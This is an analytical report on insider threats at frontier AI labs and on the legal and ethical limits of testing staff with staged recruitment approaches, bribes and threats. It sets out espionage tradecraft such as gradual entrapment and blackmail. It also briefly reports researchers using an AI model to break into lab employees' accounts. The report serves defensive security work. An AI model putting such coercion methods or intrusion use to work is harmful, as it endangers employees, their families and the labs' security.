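# Testing AI lab staff against recruitment and coercion: the legal and ethical limits

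## How states recruit and coerce insiders, and why AI labs are targets

Testing staff against recruitment means finding out, before a real adversary does, how people with access to an organisation's secrets would respond if an outsider tried to make them a source. Many companies already test their security by paying specialists to attack their networks and send staff fraudulent emails. Recruitment is harder to test because adversaries use bribery, seduction, blackmail and threats to relatives, and an employer who copied these methods would often break the law or harm the employee. The problem now concerns frontier AI labs in particular, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable AI systems.

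An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or knowledge, from the chief scientist to a cleaner with a key card. A recruitment approach is contact in which an outside party tries to turn an insider into a source through money, flattery, ideology, romance or pressure. Coercion is pressure through threats, such as threats to expose a secret or harm a relative.

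### What a lab has that is worth stealing

A trained AI model consists of its weights, a very large set of learned numbers, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes weights from algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to build. A thief who steals weights can use that one model at once, but a thief who has the chips, data and engineers can apply a stolen insight to every model they train afterwards. Better algorithms have brought large gains, halving the computing power that a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold improvement each year.

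For a recruiter, the important difference between weights and insights is size. Weights form an enormous file that a lab can keep on guarded servers, but an insight may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. An employee can memorize it, and no search of their laptop will find it.

The labs have also grown quickly, and their staff often move between competitors. In a Wall Street Journal report that Mint republished, Phil Venables, a former security chief of Google Cloud, argued that concentrating so much value in so few companies makes them bigger targets. Randy Watt, whose firm sells security assessments, said that catching one spy means "there are half a dozen out there". He offered no basis for the figure. Both men have a commercial interest in companies taking the threat seriously (Venables invests in a firm that sells software for detecting insider risk).

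There is better evidence about how much an ordinary employee could reach. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that anyone with access to the company's code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work, because most of the code sat in a single repository. OpenAI said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights. Even by OpenAI's account, a recruiter would not always have needed a senior researcher to learn about the company's projects.

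### The usual course of a recruitment

An intelligence service first looks for someone with useful access and a circumstance it can exploit, such as debt, a grievance, ambition, sympathy for a cause, or family within the service's reach. A recruiter then makes contact under an innocent pretext, for example a conference conversation, a consulting enquiry or a friendship. The recruiter starts with small requests, often for barely confidential material, and the target gets used to saying yes. Payment or pressure usually comes later, when the requests have become serious.

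The small requests can themselves create the pressure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how an adversary persuades someone to take a minor illegitimate step by pretending it is harmless, then tells them it was a major and possibly criminal breach and threatens to report them unless they continue. Someone who would refuse a bribe may therefore still end up being blackmailed. A test staged at first contact also does not measure how the same person would behave a year later, when frightened and already compromised.

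Not every operation follows this course. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list seven routes under human intelligence, the trade's name for getting secrets through people:

- Bribes and cooperation cover paying or persuading an insider. Their examples are Ana Montes, a US intelligence analyst whose motive was political, and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent whose motive was money.
- Extortion replaces the benefit with a threat of physical, legal, financial or other harm.
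- Seduction includes romantic relationships that agents keep up for years in order to stay close to someone with information. An agent who works this way is a honey pot. (Security engineers use the same word for a fake file or server that they plant to catch intruders, which is better called a decoy.)
- Candidate placement reverses the order of events: the adversary trains its own person to be a strong job applicant and the lab hires them.
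- Organisational leverage works on the company, for instance through an investment or grant that looks innocent until the investor uses it to force access.
- Former employees take what they know with them, and may not realise that a piece of it is proprietary.
- Elicitation is conversation that draws out information from someone who does not know that anyone is collecting it.

The last two don't require betrayal. A researcher who explains their work over dinner at a conference may be loyal but talkative, and that calls for a different remedy than bribery does.

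### Who can mount such an operation

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues match defences to attackers using a scale of five "operational capacities" from RAND's 2024 report on model weights. Each level represents the people, time and money an attacker uses for a single operation.

| Level | People and time | Budget up to | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
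| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies; also disgruntled insiders |
| 4 | 100 people of varied skills, a year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | $1 billion | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

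Attackers at levels 4 and 5 also have state resources such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. The top cyber powers can run more than 100 level 4 operations a year. Insiders have far less money and expertise than criminal groups, but they start with access that outsiders lack. The scale puts both at level 3 because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment.

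Twenty specialists, ten in person and ten by correspondence, contributed to a RAND workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They consistently ranked human intelligence as the top threat and rated it highly feasible for attackers at every level of the scale. Their informed opinion should carry some weight, but only three of them specialized in human-intelligence attacks. They were also ranking threats to algorithmic insights, which leak through talk far more easily than weights do. When reporting the ranking, the RAND team singles out the employee who lets something slip in casual conversation or a conference talk. The ranking is therefore poor evidence of how many lab employees would take money from a foreign government, which is the question most proposals for testing are meant to answer.

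### Three cases

The clearest public case of recruitment comes from a social media company. In 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia, and he was sentenced to 42 months in prison. According to Mint, prosecutors said at the trial that he had passed on private information about users linked to critics of the kingdom in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars. When the case began in 2019, prosecutors also charged Ali Alzabarah, another former Twitter employee, and Ahmed Almutairi, a Saudi citizen who had worked for the royal family. They accused all three of acting for Saudi Arabia without registering as foreign agents, according to a Voice of America report relayed in Zerkalo's *Бывших сотрудников Twitter обвинили в шпионаже в пользу Саудовской Аравии*. Saudi Arabia wanted information about people rather than technology.

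Linwei Ding's case is the best-known theft from an AI company. Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. The files covered the chips, networking and software of the supercomputers Google uses to train AI models. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, a young Chinese company offered to make him chief technology officer some months after the copying began. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, and later that year he applied to a government-backed programme that recruits technical talent to the country. Prosecutors said that while he was abroad promoting his company, an intern used his badge to make it seem that he was at the office.

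In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. An FBI official hailed it as the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to The Indian Express in *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). On 20 August, federal judge Vince Chhabria threw out the economic espionage convictions, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He held that no rational jury could have been sure that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months, above the standard range of zero to six months, according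 to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

Ding is appealing. MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* that the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, and Hess (2026) reported sanctions on five Chinese entities in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. The case that has held up in court is that Ding stole to build a career and a business. Nobody has proved that a state recruited him, and by the prosecutors' dates the copying started before the job offer. A staged offer could at most have caught him at something he was already doing.

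The third case is still open. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The US Department of Justice (2026), in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, named the suspect as Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer whom the company had employed since July 2025. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him only with using a device to intercept oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison, and not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. He has pleaded not guilty.

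In a filing of 23 November, described in The Straits Times article *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), prosecutors said that the engineer's computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from September, sorted by date and renamed by subject. They also said that he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. According to another filing, reported by Reuters in The Indian Express, he used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and a Saudi royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. His lawyers say that he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government.

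Yet the week before the release hearing of 24 November, prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government. At the hearing, one of them said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," as quoted in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On 25 November the Justice Department asked for him to be returned to custody, citing his Saudi connections, and a judge was due to hear that request on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). The trial is set for 20 January, though the defence plans to seek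 a delay.

A royal's job offer to a Saudi AI engineer could be ordinary hiring or the first step in recruiting an insider, and no public evidence shows which. Someone at OpenAI exposed the operation, whoever it was for, by finding the recorder.

### Pressure through relatives abroad

None of the published accounts of these three cases describes a threat against the employee or the employee's family. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still place threats against family members at the extreme end of extortion, again following the 2024 RAND report. An intelligence service that cannot reach an engineer in San Francisco may easily reach a parent or brother in the engineer's home country. The engineer may have done nothing that a background check could detect.

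Nobody can easily say how often lab staff face such threats. A person threatened this way has good reason to keep quiet, since reporting it may endanger the relative and damage their employer's trust in them. The lack of court cases is therefore only weak evidence that the practice is rare, though it is no evidence that the practice is common. Many people may be exposed, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, and much of the world's top AI talent comes from China. Some officials in the Trump administration treat the employment of foreign nationals as a security weakness in itself, which also raises questions of discrimination.

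### What the labs tell their staff

So far the labs' best-documented response is training. In one scenario that OpenAI gives its employees, a spy who regularly brings a child to a San Francisco playground befriends a parent from the company and asks about work. People familiar with the sessions told the Wall Street Journal, in a report republished by Mint, that the company also warns of offers of money, eavesdroppers in cafes and honey pots. In one story, an American diplomat in Russia turned away a blonde woman who came to his hotel room with champagne, and the spies then sent a red-haired woman and, after her, a young man.

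Staff are also advised to leave clothing with the company's logo at the office, use laptop privacy screens on public transport, and wipe whiteboards clean in case someone has recruited or coerced the kitchen or cleaning staff. Anthropic and Google have given their employees similar warnings.

All of this teaches people to recognise an approach, mainly at first contact, when a friendly stranger is easiest to shake off. None of the accounts includes a measure of whether it works. Recognition is also not enough, since a person who takes a bribe usually knows it is a bribe.

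### What a red team does, and where it stops

A red team is a group of testers whom an organisation authorises to attack it as a real adversary would, within agreed limits. Much of its work is technical, but some is social engineering, which means getting access or information by deceiving people instead of breaking into systems. In phishing, testers send an email that imitates a trusted sender and count who clicks or types in a password. In a pretext call, a tester phones the help desk pretending to be, for example, a colleague locked out of an account. Tailgating is following an employee through a secure door, perhaps with both hands full so that the employee holds it open.

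According to the security firm Hacktron AI, three of its researchers used an Anthropic AI model in July 2026 to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and gained access to some internal systems, including the shared code repository. OpenAI thanked the researchers.

Phishing, pretext calls and tailgating rely on an employee making a mistake, such as believing an email or holding a door. Recruitment requires the employee to decide knowingly, often over months, to help an outsider against the employer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they classify social engineering under the theft of login credentials, separately from the seven human-intelligence routes. A red team may go slightly beyond inducing mistakes, for example by having a tester pose as a curious fellow researcher to see what people reveal. But it does not ordinarily pay an engineer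 for secrets, start a love affair or threaten anyone's family. Its contract will also commonly forbid bribes and threats, so employees' response to a real recruiter goes untested.

People who want to close that gap disagree about how. Some favour the simulated approach, in which the employer stages a recruitment attempt, or has someone else stage one, to see how an employee responds. It resembles the integrity test, or integrity sting, a staged opportunity to act corruptly. Others accept some deception but would not let private testers use bribes or threats. More cautious people prefer the tabletop exercise, in which participants discuss a scenario they know is invented, and the test of controls, in which testers assume that an insider has already been recruited and ask what that person could take. Some would leave live approaches to state counterintelligence officers. Officers who run a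 sting on a particular person need to consider its predicate, the prior factual grounds for suspicion that justify it, and entrapment, which is inducing someone to commit an offence they would not otherwise have committed.

Two more terms are relevant to all of these proposals. Co-determination is the legal right of elected staff bodies, such as German works councils, to approve or refuse certain workplace measures, so a lab may not be free to do in its Munich office what it does in California. The base rate is the share of a population that has a given trait before any test is run, here the share of lab staff who would say yes to a real recruiter. That share cannot be estimated from three prosecutions, one of them unfinished.

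## The case for testing staff with simulated approaches

Court records cannot show how most lab employees would respond to a recruiter, but a lab could learn something by sending a simulated one. A company that hires a red team to attack its network is testing its security rather than assuming it, and advocates want labs to test their staff against recruitment in the same way. The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence as highly feasible for attackers at every level, so advocates can fairly ask why labs do not test for it.

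### The argument from verification

RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights describes five security levels for labs, matched to five levels of attacker. A lab at level 4 should be able to stop most standard operations by leading state-backed hacking groups and many intelligence agencies. The report recommends red-teaming from level 2 up, with more rigor at higher levels. It also warns that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, and human intelligence is one of its nine categories. If a lab passes every technical test and announces that it can withstand a state, but nobody has ever tried to recruit its staff, it is guessing about how they would respond.

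Expert judgement cannot easily fill the gap. RAND asked specialists to score how feasible 38 attack methods would be for each level of attacker. Their scores were fairly close for digital attacks but varied widely for human intelligence, and they disagreed more about states than about weaker attackers. Only two of the 32 people interviewed specialised in insider threats. When experts disagree this much, even a rough experiment may be more useful than asking for more opinions.

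Labs may already train their staff, but an announced exercise mostly measures knowledge, because everyone in the room knows that the stranger is a spy and that the right answer is to report him. OpenAI's scenario of the friendly parent at the playground is easy to solve in a training session. It is harder at a real playground, where the parent is pleasant, the question sounds harmless, and refusing to answer feels rude. An employer can see how people behave in that situation only if they don't know it is a test. Some police forces already accept this reasoning and stage opportunities for their own officers to act corruptly, although how well those stings work is a separate question.

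The most persuasive argument for simulated approaches is that they test reporting, and it does not depend on a promise to find traitors. For a lab to stop a recruitment early, the employee has to notice that something is odd and tell the security team, which then has to take the report seriously and warn other people who may be receiving similar messages. A simulated approach can test each of these steps, including the security team's. It might show, for example, that an employee reported the contact within an hour but the report went unread for a week.

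Reporting also matters because a recruiter may contact several people. Suppose a foreign service approaches ten employees, and each independently has a one in five chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. If each has only a one in twenty chance, the figure falls to about 40 percent. A lab that raises its reporting rate can therefore greatly improve its chance of learning about a recruitment attempt, even if it never learns which of its engineers would take money. It gains less against a patient service that approaches only one employee, because the lab then depends on that person to report it.

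Advocates can also argue that testing randomly chosen staff is fairer than screening by nationality, because the results depend on what people do rather than where they were born.

### A ladder of tests

Simulated approaches range from a mildly deceptive email to something close to a crime. The table lists possible tests in rough order of the pressure they place on the employee, starting with an announced scenario with no deception. The last column shows whether published proposals for securing AI labs support each test.

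| Test | What the employee experiences | What it would measure | Support in published proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced scenario | A discussion of an invented approach | Knowledge of warning signs and rules | Yes, and labs already do it |
| Phishing email | A false message from a trusted sender | Whether they click, and whether they report it | Yes, under general drills |
| Fake recruiter online | A message about a job from an invented profile | Whether they reply, what they disclose in writing, whether they report it | Implied by drills that check reporting |
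| Probing conversation at a conference | Questions from a supposed fellow researcher | Where they stop talking, and whether they mention it afterwards | Implied by drills that check reporting |
| Paid-consulting offer | A fee from an invented firm for an hour's advice | Whether they check who is paying and ask the employer first | Unclear |
| Explicit bribe | Money for a named file or secret | Willingness to betray the employer for that sum, on that day | None by name |
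| Threat | A warning that someone will expose or hurt them | Behaviour under fear | None |
| Pressure on relatives | A claim that a family member is in danger | Behaviour when someone else would pay for a refusal | None |

What the tests measure changes most between two steps of the ladder, the consulting offer and the explicit bribe. Up to the consulting offer, the employee may not realise that an adversary is involved, so the test measures alertness, discretion and the habit of reporting. Someone offered an explicit bribe knows that the request is wrong, so the test measures loyalty.

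Loyalty tests are hard to interpret. An engineer who accepts a bribe may be planning to tell the security team in the morning, and one who refuses may have guessed that the offer was fake. Turning down $5,000 also doesn't show what someone would do for $500,000, and to test that, a tester would have to make the larger offer believable.

When a conversation test succeeds, the tester learns real secrets, such as an unpublished training method that a researcher explains at a conference. A lab would have to use testers it already trusts with such secrets, or limit the questions to a marked piece of information that would do no damage if it got out. Either choice makes the test a little less realistic.

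A simulated threat inflicts much of the harm it is supposed to imitate, because an employee who believes that someone is about to hurt her brother is as frightened as she would be if it were true. A mild version would not measure the same thing.

### Who has proposed what

RAND comes closest to endorsing simulated approaches. At level 2 it recommends "active drills to identify and educate noncompliant employees". At level 3 it recommends training staff to recognise when someone is approaching them and giving them clear guidelines for reporting. It adds in brackets that the security team should preferably stage attacks to check whether employees report them. This is the clearest support for the reporting test, although RAND mentions neither fake recruiters nor money.

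At level 4, RAND lists "occasional employee integrity testing". It explains this in one sentence, saying that the predictive reliability of the different approaches is unclear but that at least some forms of testing have been shown to deter misconduct. RAND does not define the term, which could mean a sting of the kind that some police forces run. In personnel psychology, though, an integrity test is usually a written questionnaire that employers use to predict theft or dishonesty at work. RAND's remark about prediction fits a questionnaire better, but its remark about deterrence fits a sting better, since a questionnaire is unlikely to deter anyone. Citing RAND as having recommended staged bribery therefore overstates what it wrote.

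RAND also offers its whole list of measures as information for security teams, not as a compliance regime. The interviewees did not all back every item, and at levels 4 and 5 they disagreed most about measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Covert testing of staff could well cause such harm.

Much of RAND's advice on insiders is about testing controls. At level 3, an outside red team receives employee credentials and tries to do what a malicious insider could do. At level 4, a team starts at the server that holds the weights and looks for ways to get information out. Neither test depends on whether a particular employee would agree to help a foreign state.

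In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the RAND report's first-named author, proposes that the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA lead quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems. The exercises would use physical intrusion, social engineering, previously unknown software flaws and other techniques to mirror highly capable adversaries, and would include tests with insider credentials. An exercise run partly by the CIA could plausibly include a simulated recruitment, since recruiting people is a large part of the agency's work, but Nevo does not propose one. His recommendations on personnel are better background screening, tighter access controls and clear procedures for staff who need to contact the government about suspicious activity or threats.

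The most detailed personnel rules come from a task force that aims to make level 5 security possible for American labs by 2028 or 2029. It has a working group on personnel security, and its contributors include security officials from OpenAI and Anthropic (Institute for Security and Technology, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft dated March, divides all positions into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of model weights. Everyone would complete a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The lab would rescreen people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the third level and above would have to report foreign contacts, and those at the fourth and above would also have to give notice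 of travel. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times in the most sensitive areas.

A simulated approach could check whether staff obey a duty to report foreign contacts. Otherwise, a lab learns only about the contacts that people choose to declare. The draft's personnel controls include no such check, but this is weak evidence that the task force rejected the idea. Thiergart and colleagues concentrated this first version on measures that need years of preparation, such as buildings and specialised chips, whereas a lab could organise a fake recruiter in a few weeks. They also leave the details of vetting and monitoring to a separate framework. They concede that private vetting is inherently limited and that labs may need government help to reach an adequate standard.

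Other proposals emphasise different measures. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, suggests that the government support personnel security through legislation, intelligence about insider threats and higher security standards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build their security levels around compartmentalisation, which limits how much any one person knows. A recruited employee then has less to give away, whether or not the lab can predict who will be recruited.

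These documents support checking whether staff report an approach, and RAND's does so explicitly. None proposes that a lab offer its staff an explicit bribe or that testers threaten employees or their relatives. The argument from verification, taken to its conclusion, does lead to bribery testing.

### What a mild test can reveal about a severe one

One objection is that the tests people are willing to defend are the least informative. An engineer who reports a fake recruiter on a networking site has shown that she can spot a suspicious approach, but not that she would resist an offer of half a million dollars or a threatening phone call about her father.

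The best reply is that real recruitment often looks like the milder tests. In practice, a recruiter need not say whom they work for and can shape the story to suit the target, although RAND points out that people without experience of human intelligence tend to imagine a spy who must openly persuade, pay or threaten an employee to betray the organisation. An employee who thinks labs are too secretive can be offered a way to make them more open, and one who thinks AI is advancing too fast can be offered a supposed way to slow it down. Payment can also seem innocent, for instance as a fee for trying out a demo product. A paid-consulting offer is therefore a realistic form of bribery, since the person taking the money may never think of it as a bribe.

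When blackmail starts with a small favour, an employee who reports the request never gives the recruiter anything to hold over them. Testing how staff respond to the early steps of such gradual recruitment is useful even if it doesn't measure their courage.

Advocates' second reply is that testing is a deterrent. If employees know that some approaches are staged, a person tempted by a real offer cannot be sure who is behind it, and a real recruiter has more reason to expect a report. This could deter serious bribes even if the lab stages only mild approaches. Staff must know the programme exists for this to work, so the lab would have to announce the policy while keeping individual tests secret.

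An announced programme would also give real recruiters an excuse. If an employee challenged them, they could claim the approach was a security test, congratulate the employee on passing and ask them not to spoil it for colleagues. The lab would need a rule that staff report every approach, including any described as a test, and a quick way for staff to check whether it was one.

Neither reply addresses recruitment that skips the early steps. A state that gets its own trained candidate hired does not need to approach anyone at the lab. According to prosecutors, Linwei Ding had already begun copying Google's files when a Chinese company offered him a job. Recruiters also look for people with debts or a grievance, while a random test mostly reaches people with neither. A lab that runs such tests could reasonably publish the share of staff who reported a staged approach within a day, but it could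 not infer from that figure that its staff would refuse a bribe.

Coercion is the hardest case, because a threat against a relative can be the first contact. At level 5, RAND recommends guards, counterintelligence support and other help for senior officials and people who handle sensitive material, to make them harder to threaten or extort. These measures cover only the officials and employees, not their relatives.

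## The case against bribes and threats by private testers

A lab that wanted to stage a bribe or a threat would probably hire a security firm to do it, and such firms already work under rules about what they may do to a client's staff. Some of the most demanding rules come from banking. Banks in the European Union pay testers to attack their live systems as a hostile state or criminal gang would, without the knowledge of the bank's own defenders. Under the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the contract for these tests should list prohibited activities, including unauthorised destruction of equipment and "blackmail; threatening or bribing employees". The same limits apply when a bank uses its own staff as testers. The framework does not bind AI labs, though the European Central Bank wrote it so that companies outside finance could use it.

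### How far the banking rules let testers go

The ECB's framework lets testers deceive a bank's employees. They may enter the bank under false pretences, trick staff by email, by phone or in person, and collect their passwords. The ECB's *Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025) lets the firms that gather intelligence for a test use human sources covertly, provided they show "strong ethical behaviour". Its *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) says those firms need to know who a bank's crucial employees are and whether they are "usable" for the attack, and that testers should aspire to mimic a state. The ECB has therefore probably considered what a recruiter could do with a bank's employees, and it still does not allow bribes or threats.

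The ECB also admits that real attackers, who may have months to prepare and no moral or legal constraints, can obtain things that testers cannot. To make up for this, the few people at the bank who know about the test can give the testers a "leg-up", such as access to a network or a description of an internal system. This help should be something that an advanced attacker with more time and no scruples could have obtained. Testers can therefore find out what a bribed administrator could do to the bank without bribing one, but not whether the administrator would have taken the bribe.

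The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs compulsory tests of important financial firms, is less explicit. It follows TIBER-EU closely and repeats most of its list of forbidden activities almost word for word, but omits blackmail, threats and bribes without giving a reason. The omission is hard to read as permission, because the regulation also requires every test plan to set ethical boundaries for social engineering and treats unethical conduct as a risk that could leave a firm without its official attestation for the test. Perhaps the drafters thought the criminal law already covered these acts.

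CREST, which accredits security-testing firms, says more loosely that testing under its framework for financial firms takes place on live systems "unless legal or ethical constraints apply". A lab that copied CREST's wording or the Commission's list into a contract would leave its testers to work out whether they could offer an engineer money. The ECB's *Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) is a better model because it requires testers to write down, before they start, which techniques they may and may not use and how they will protect the privacy of the people involved.

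### Bribery and the employer's consent

A company can authorise an attack on itself. The ECB expects that a bank's full consent will "mitigate many of the legal concerns", but still prohibits everyone involved from doing anything illegal or unethical. How much consent helps depends largely on whom the particular offence is meant to protect.

The lab's consent helps most with bribery. Under section 641.3 of the California Penal Code, an employee commits commercial bribery by taking money from an outsider in return for using their position for the outsider's benefit, "corruptly and without the knowledge or consent of the employer". The person offering the money commits the same offence. The section applies only to bribes worth more than $250, and "corruptly" means with intent to injure or defraud the employer or a competitor. A tester whom the lab has paid to make the offer has its consent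 and does not intend to injure it, so a staged bribe is probably not a crime under this section.

The lab can consent to a test only for its own employees. Cleaners and guards often work for contractors, and the technicians in a data centre may work for a cloud company. A tester who offers one of them money needs the consent of that person's employer. Whoever approves the test at the lab also needs the authority to do so, and a security manager who hasn't told the lawyers may not have it.

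Britain's Bribery Act 2010 is less reassuring for testers, which matters to a lab with staff in London. The Act makes it an offence to offer someone a financial advantage intending that they do their job improperly, or knowing that merely accepting it would be improper. The definition has no exception for offers the employer has approved. A tester could argue that she only wanted to see how the employee would respond. That argument would help her less with the second form of the offence, because the offer tests loyalty only if accepting it would be wrong.

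The Act has a defence for conduct that is necessary for the work of the intelligence services, or of the armed forces on active service, but no similar defence for private testers. Prosecutors might well decide that charging a tester would serve no public purpose, but a security firm would be unwise to build a service on that expectation.

### Threats, and people who have agreed to nothing

An employer can let a tester copy its files, but its consent gives the tester much less protection when the test involves a threat, because the law protects the person threatened. Section 422 of the California Penal Code covers threats to kill or seriously injure someone that put the victim in sustained and reasonable fear for their own safety or that of their immediate family. It applies "even if there is no intent of actually carrying it out", so it can apply to a tester who never plans to act on the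 threat. A lab cannot consent to such a threat on an engineer's behalf, just as it cannot give a tester permission to hit her.

Extortion in California means obtaining property or something else of value from a person through force or fear. The threats that count include exposing a secret, accusing someone of a crime and reporting their immigration status, whether they concern the target or a relative. Many lab employees are foreign nationals, so a tester realistically imitating a recruiter might well use the immigration threat. She could argue that she demanded only a file that already belonged to her client. The British offence of blackmail, an unwarranted demand with menaces made for gain or to cause loss, leaves room for a similar defence. The argument might work, but it would not help a tester who demanded money to make the scene more convincing, and in California it would not be a defence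 to a charge under section 422.

An employee who signs a clause when she joins that allows tests of every kind has hardly consented to spend a night believing that her brother is about to be arrested. She may also have signed only because she wanted the job. If she recognises the threat as a test, she isn't afraid, and the lab learns little about how she behaves under fear. If she believes it, she doesn't know that she is taking part in anything she agreed to.

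A simulated threat against an employee's relative abroad involves someone who has never dealt with the lab or agreed to the test. To make the threat believable, the testers may need to collect his name, address and habits. Even if they never contact him, the employee probably will. She may phone home in a panic, on a line that the local security service monitors, and mention that somebody wants secrets from her employer. A government that had taken no interest in the family might then start to watch them. The test would have helped create the danger it was supposed to imitate, in a country where the lab may be unable to protect anyone.

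Other offences protect the state or the public, so an employer's permission does little to excuse a tester. US federal law makes it a crime to pretend to be a federal officer and act as one, so a tester can't pose as an FBI agent and demand an engineer's cooperation. A separate offence covers posing as an accredited foreign diplomat to defraud someone. California also punishes people who convincingly impersonate a real person online in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud. A tester who invented a recruiter would fall outside that rule, but one who copied a real recruiter's profile would need to be more careful.

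A recruiter who keeps pursuing someone who has said no may also commit harassment. Britain's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 applies to a course of conduct, which for a single victim means at least two occasions. A tester might try to rely on the Act's exemption for conduct pursued to prevent or detect crime, but it fits poorly when she is pestering randomly chosen employees whom nobody suspects of anything.

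### Hewlett-Packard's hired investigators

A 2006 leak inquiry at the computer maker Hewlett-Packard showed how little protection a company's approval can give the investigators it hires. The chairwoman wanted to know which director was leaking boardroom discussions to the press, and a company lawyer responsible for ethics helped run the inquiry. Investigators obtained the private phone records of people including directors, employees and journalists by contacting phone companies and pretending to be the customers, a form of pretexting. They also posed as an unhappy Hewlett-Packard insider and emailed a reporter, hoping to expose her source.

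When the methods became public, the chairwoman resigned, and California prosecutors charged her and four other people. Hewlett-Packard paid $14.5 million to settle the state's civil claims. The state prosecutions achieved little, and a judge dismissed the charges against the chairwoman in 2007, but one of the investigators pleaded guilty to federal offences. Congress also made obtaining phone records by pretexting a specific federal crime.

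The Hewlett-Packard affair is only a partial precedent, because the company was hunting for a real leak and nobody there staged a bribe or a threat. It is most useful on consent, since Hewlett-Packard had commissioned the investigation but the phone companies and their customers had not agreed to it. A lab's testers would be in much the same position if they obtained the phone records of an engineer, or of her sister, to find out whom to mention in a threat.

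### The harm a false threat does

Even if testers could word a staged threat so that it was not an offence, there would still be an ethical case against it, because frightened people may do things they can't undo. An engineer who thinks her father is in danger may send him money, tell him to leave his home or confess to her husband something she had kept from him for years, before the lab explains that nobody was in danger.

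A frightened employee may also call the police. Under TIBER-EU, the people running a test place trusted contacts at the top of the bank's chain for reporting security incidents, who can stop a false alarm before it reaches the authorities. Those contacts can stop an analyst's report to a supervisor about a strange login, but not an emergency call that an employee makes from home.

Secrecy makes staged threats more harmful. The active part of a TIBER-EU test lasts at least 12 weeks, and the defenders learn about the test only when it ends. A lab could tell the engineer after an hour that a threat was staged, but she would then have to keep quiet for weeks while her colleagues went through the same thing, because warning them would end the test.

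The lab would learn very little from staged threats, despite the suffering they cause. If an engineer hands over a file because she believes her mother is in danger, the lab could hardly discipline her, and it already knows that many people would do the same. Advocates might answer that frightening a few well-paid people is justified because a stolen model could do far more harm. That would be a serious argument if staged threats made theft much less likely. The most useful thing a lab could learn from them is whether threatened employees ask the security team for help, and it will not encourage employees to ask by threatening them itself.

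### Staged bribes do less harm

The ethical case against staged bribes is weaker than the case against staged threats. An engineer who turns down a fake offer loses a few minutes and perhaps some sleep, so employers have a point when they defend covert tests of this kind by saying that honest people have nothing to fear. That defense doesn't work for staged threats, which hurt loyal employees at least as much as disloyal ones.

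The harm falls mainly on people who say yes. A lab that offers $20,000 for a file may catch an employee who would never have met a real recruiter. Entrapment rules mainly restrain the police, so they may not protect her from her employer. Dismissing her punishes her for a temptation the lab invented and puts an angry former employee with valuable knowledge on the job market. If she stays, her colleagues have to work beside someone known to have sold a secret. Before staging any offer, a lab would have to decide whether it was prepared to dismiss or keep people who accept, and it would be better to tell staff what it had decided.

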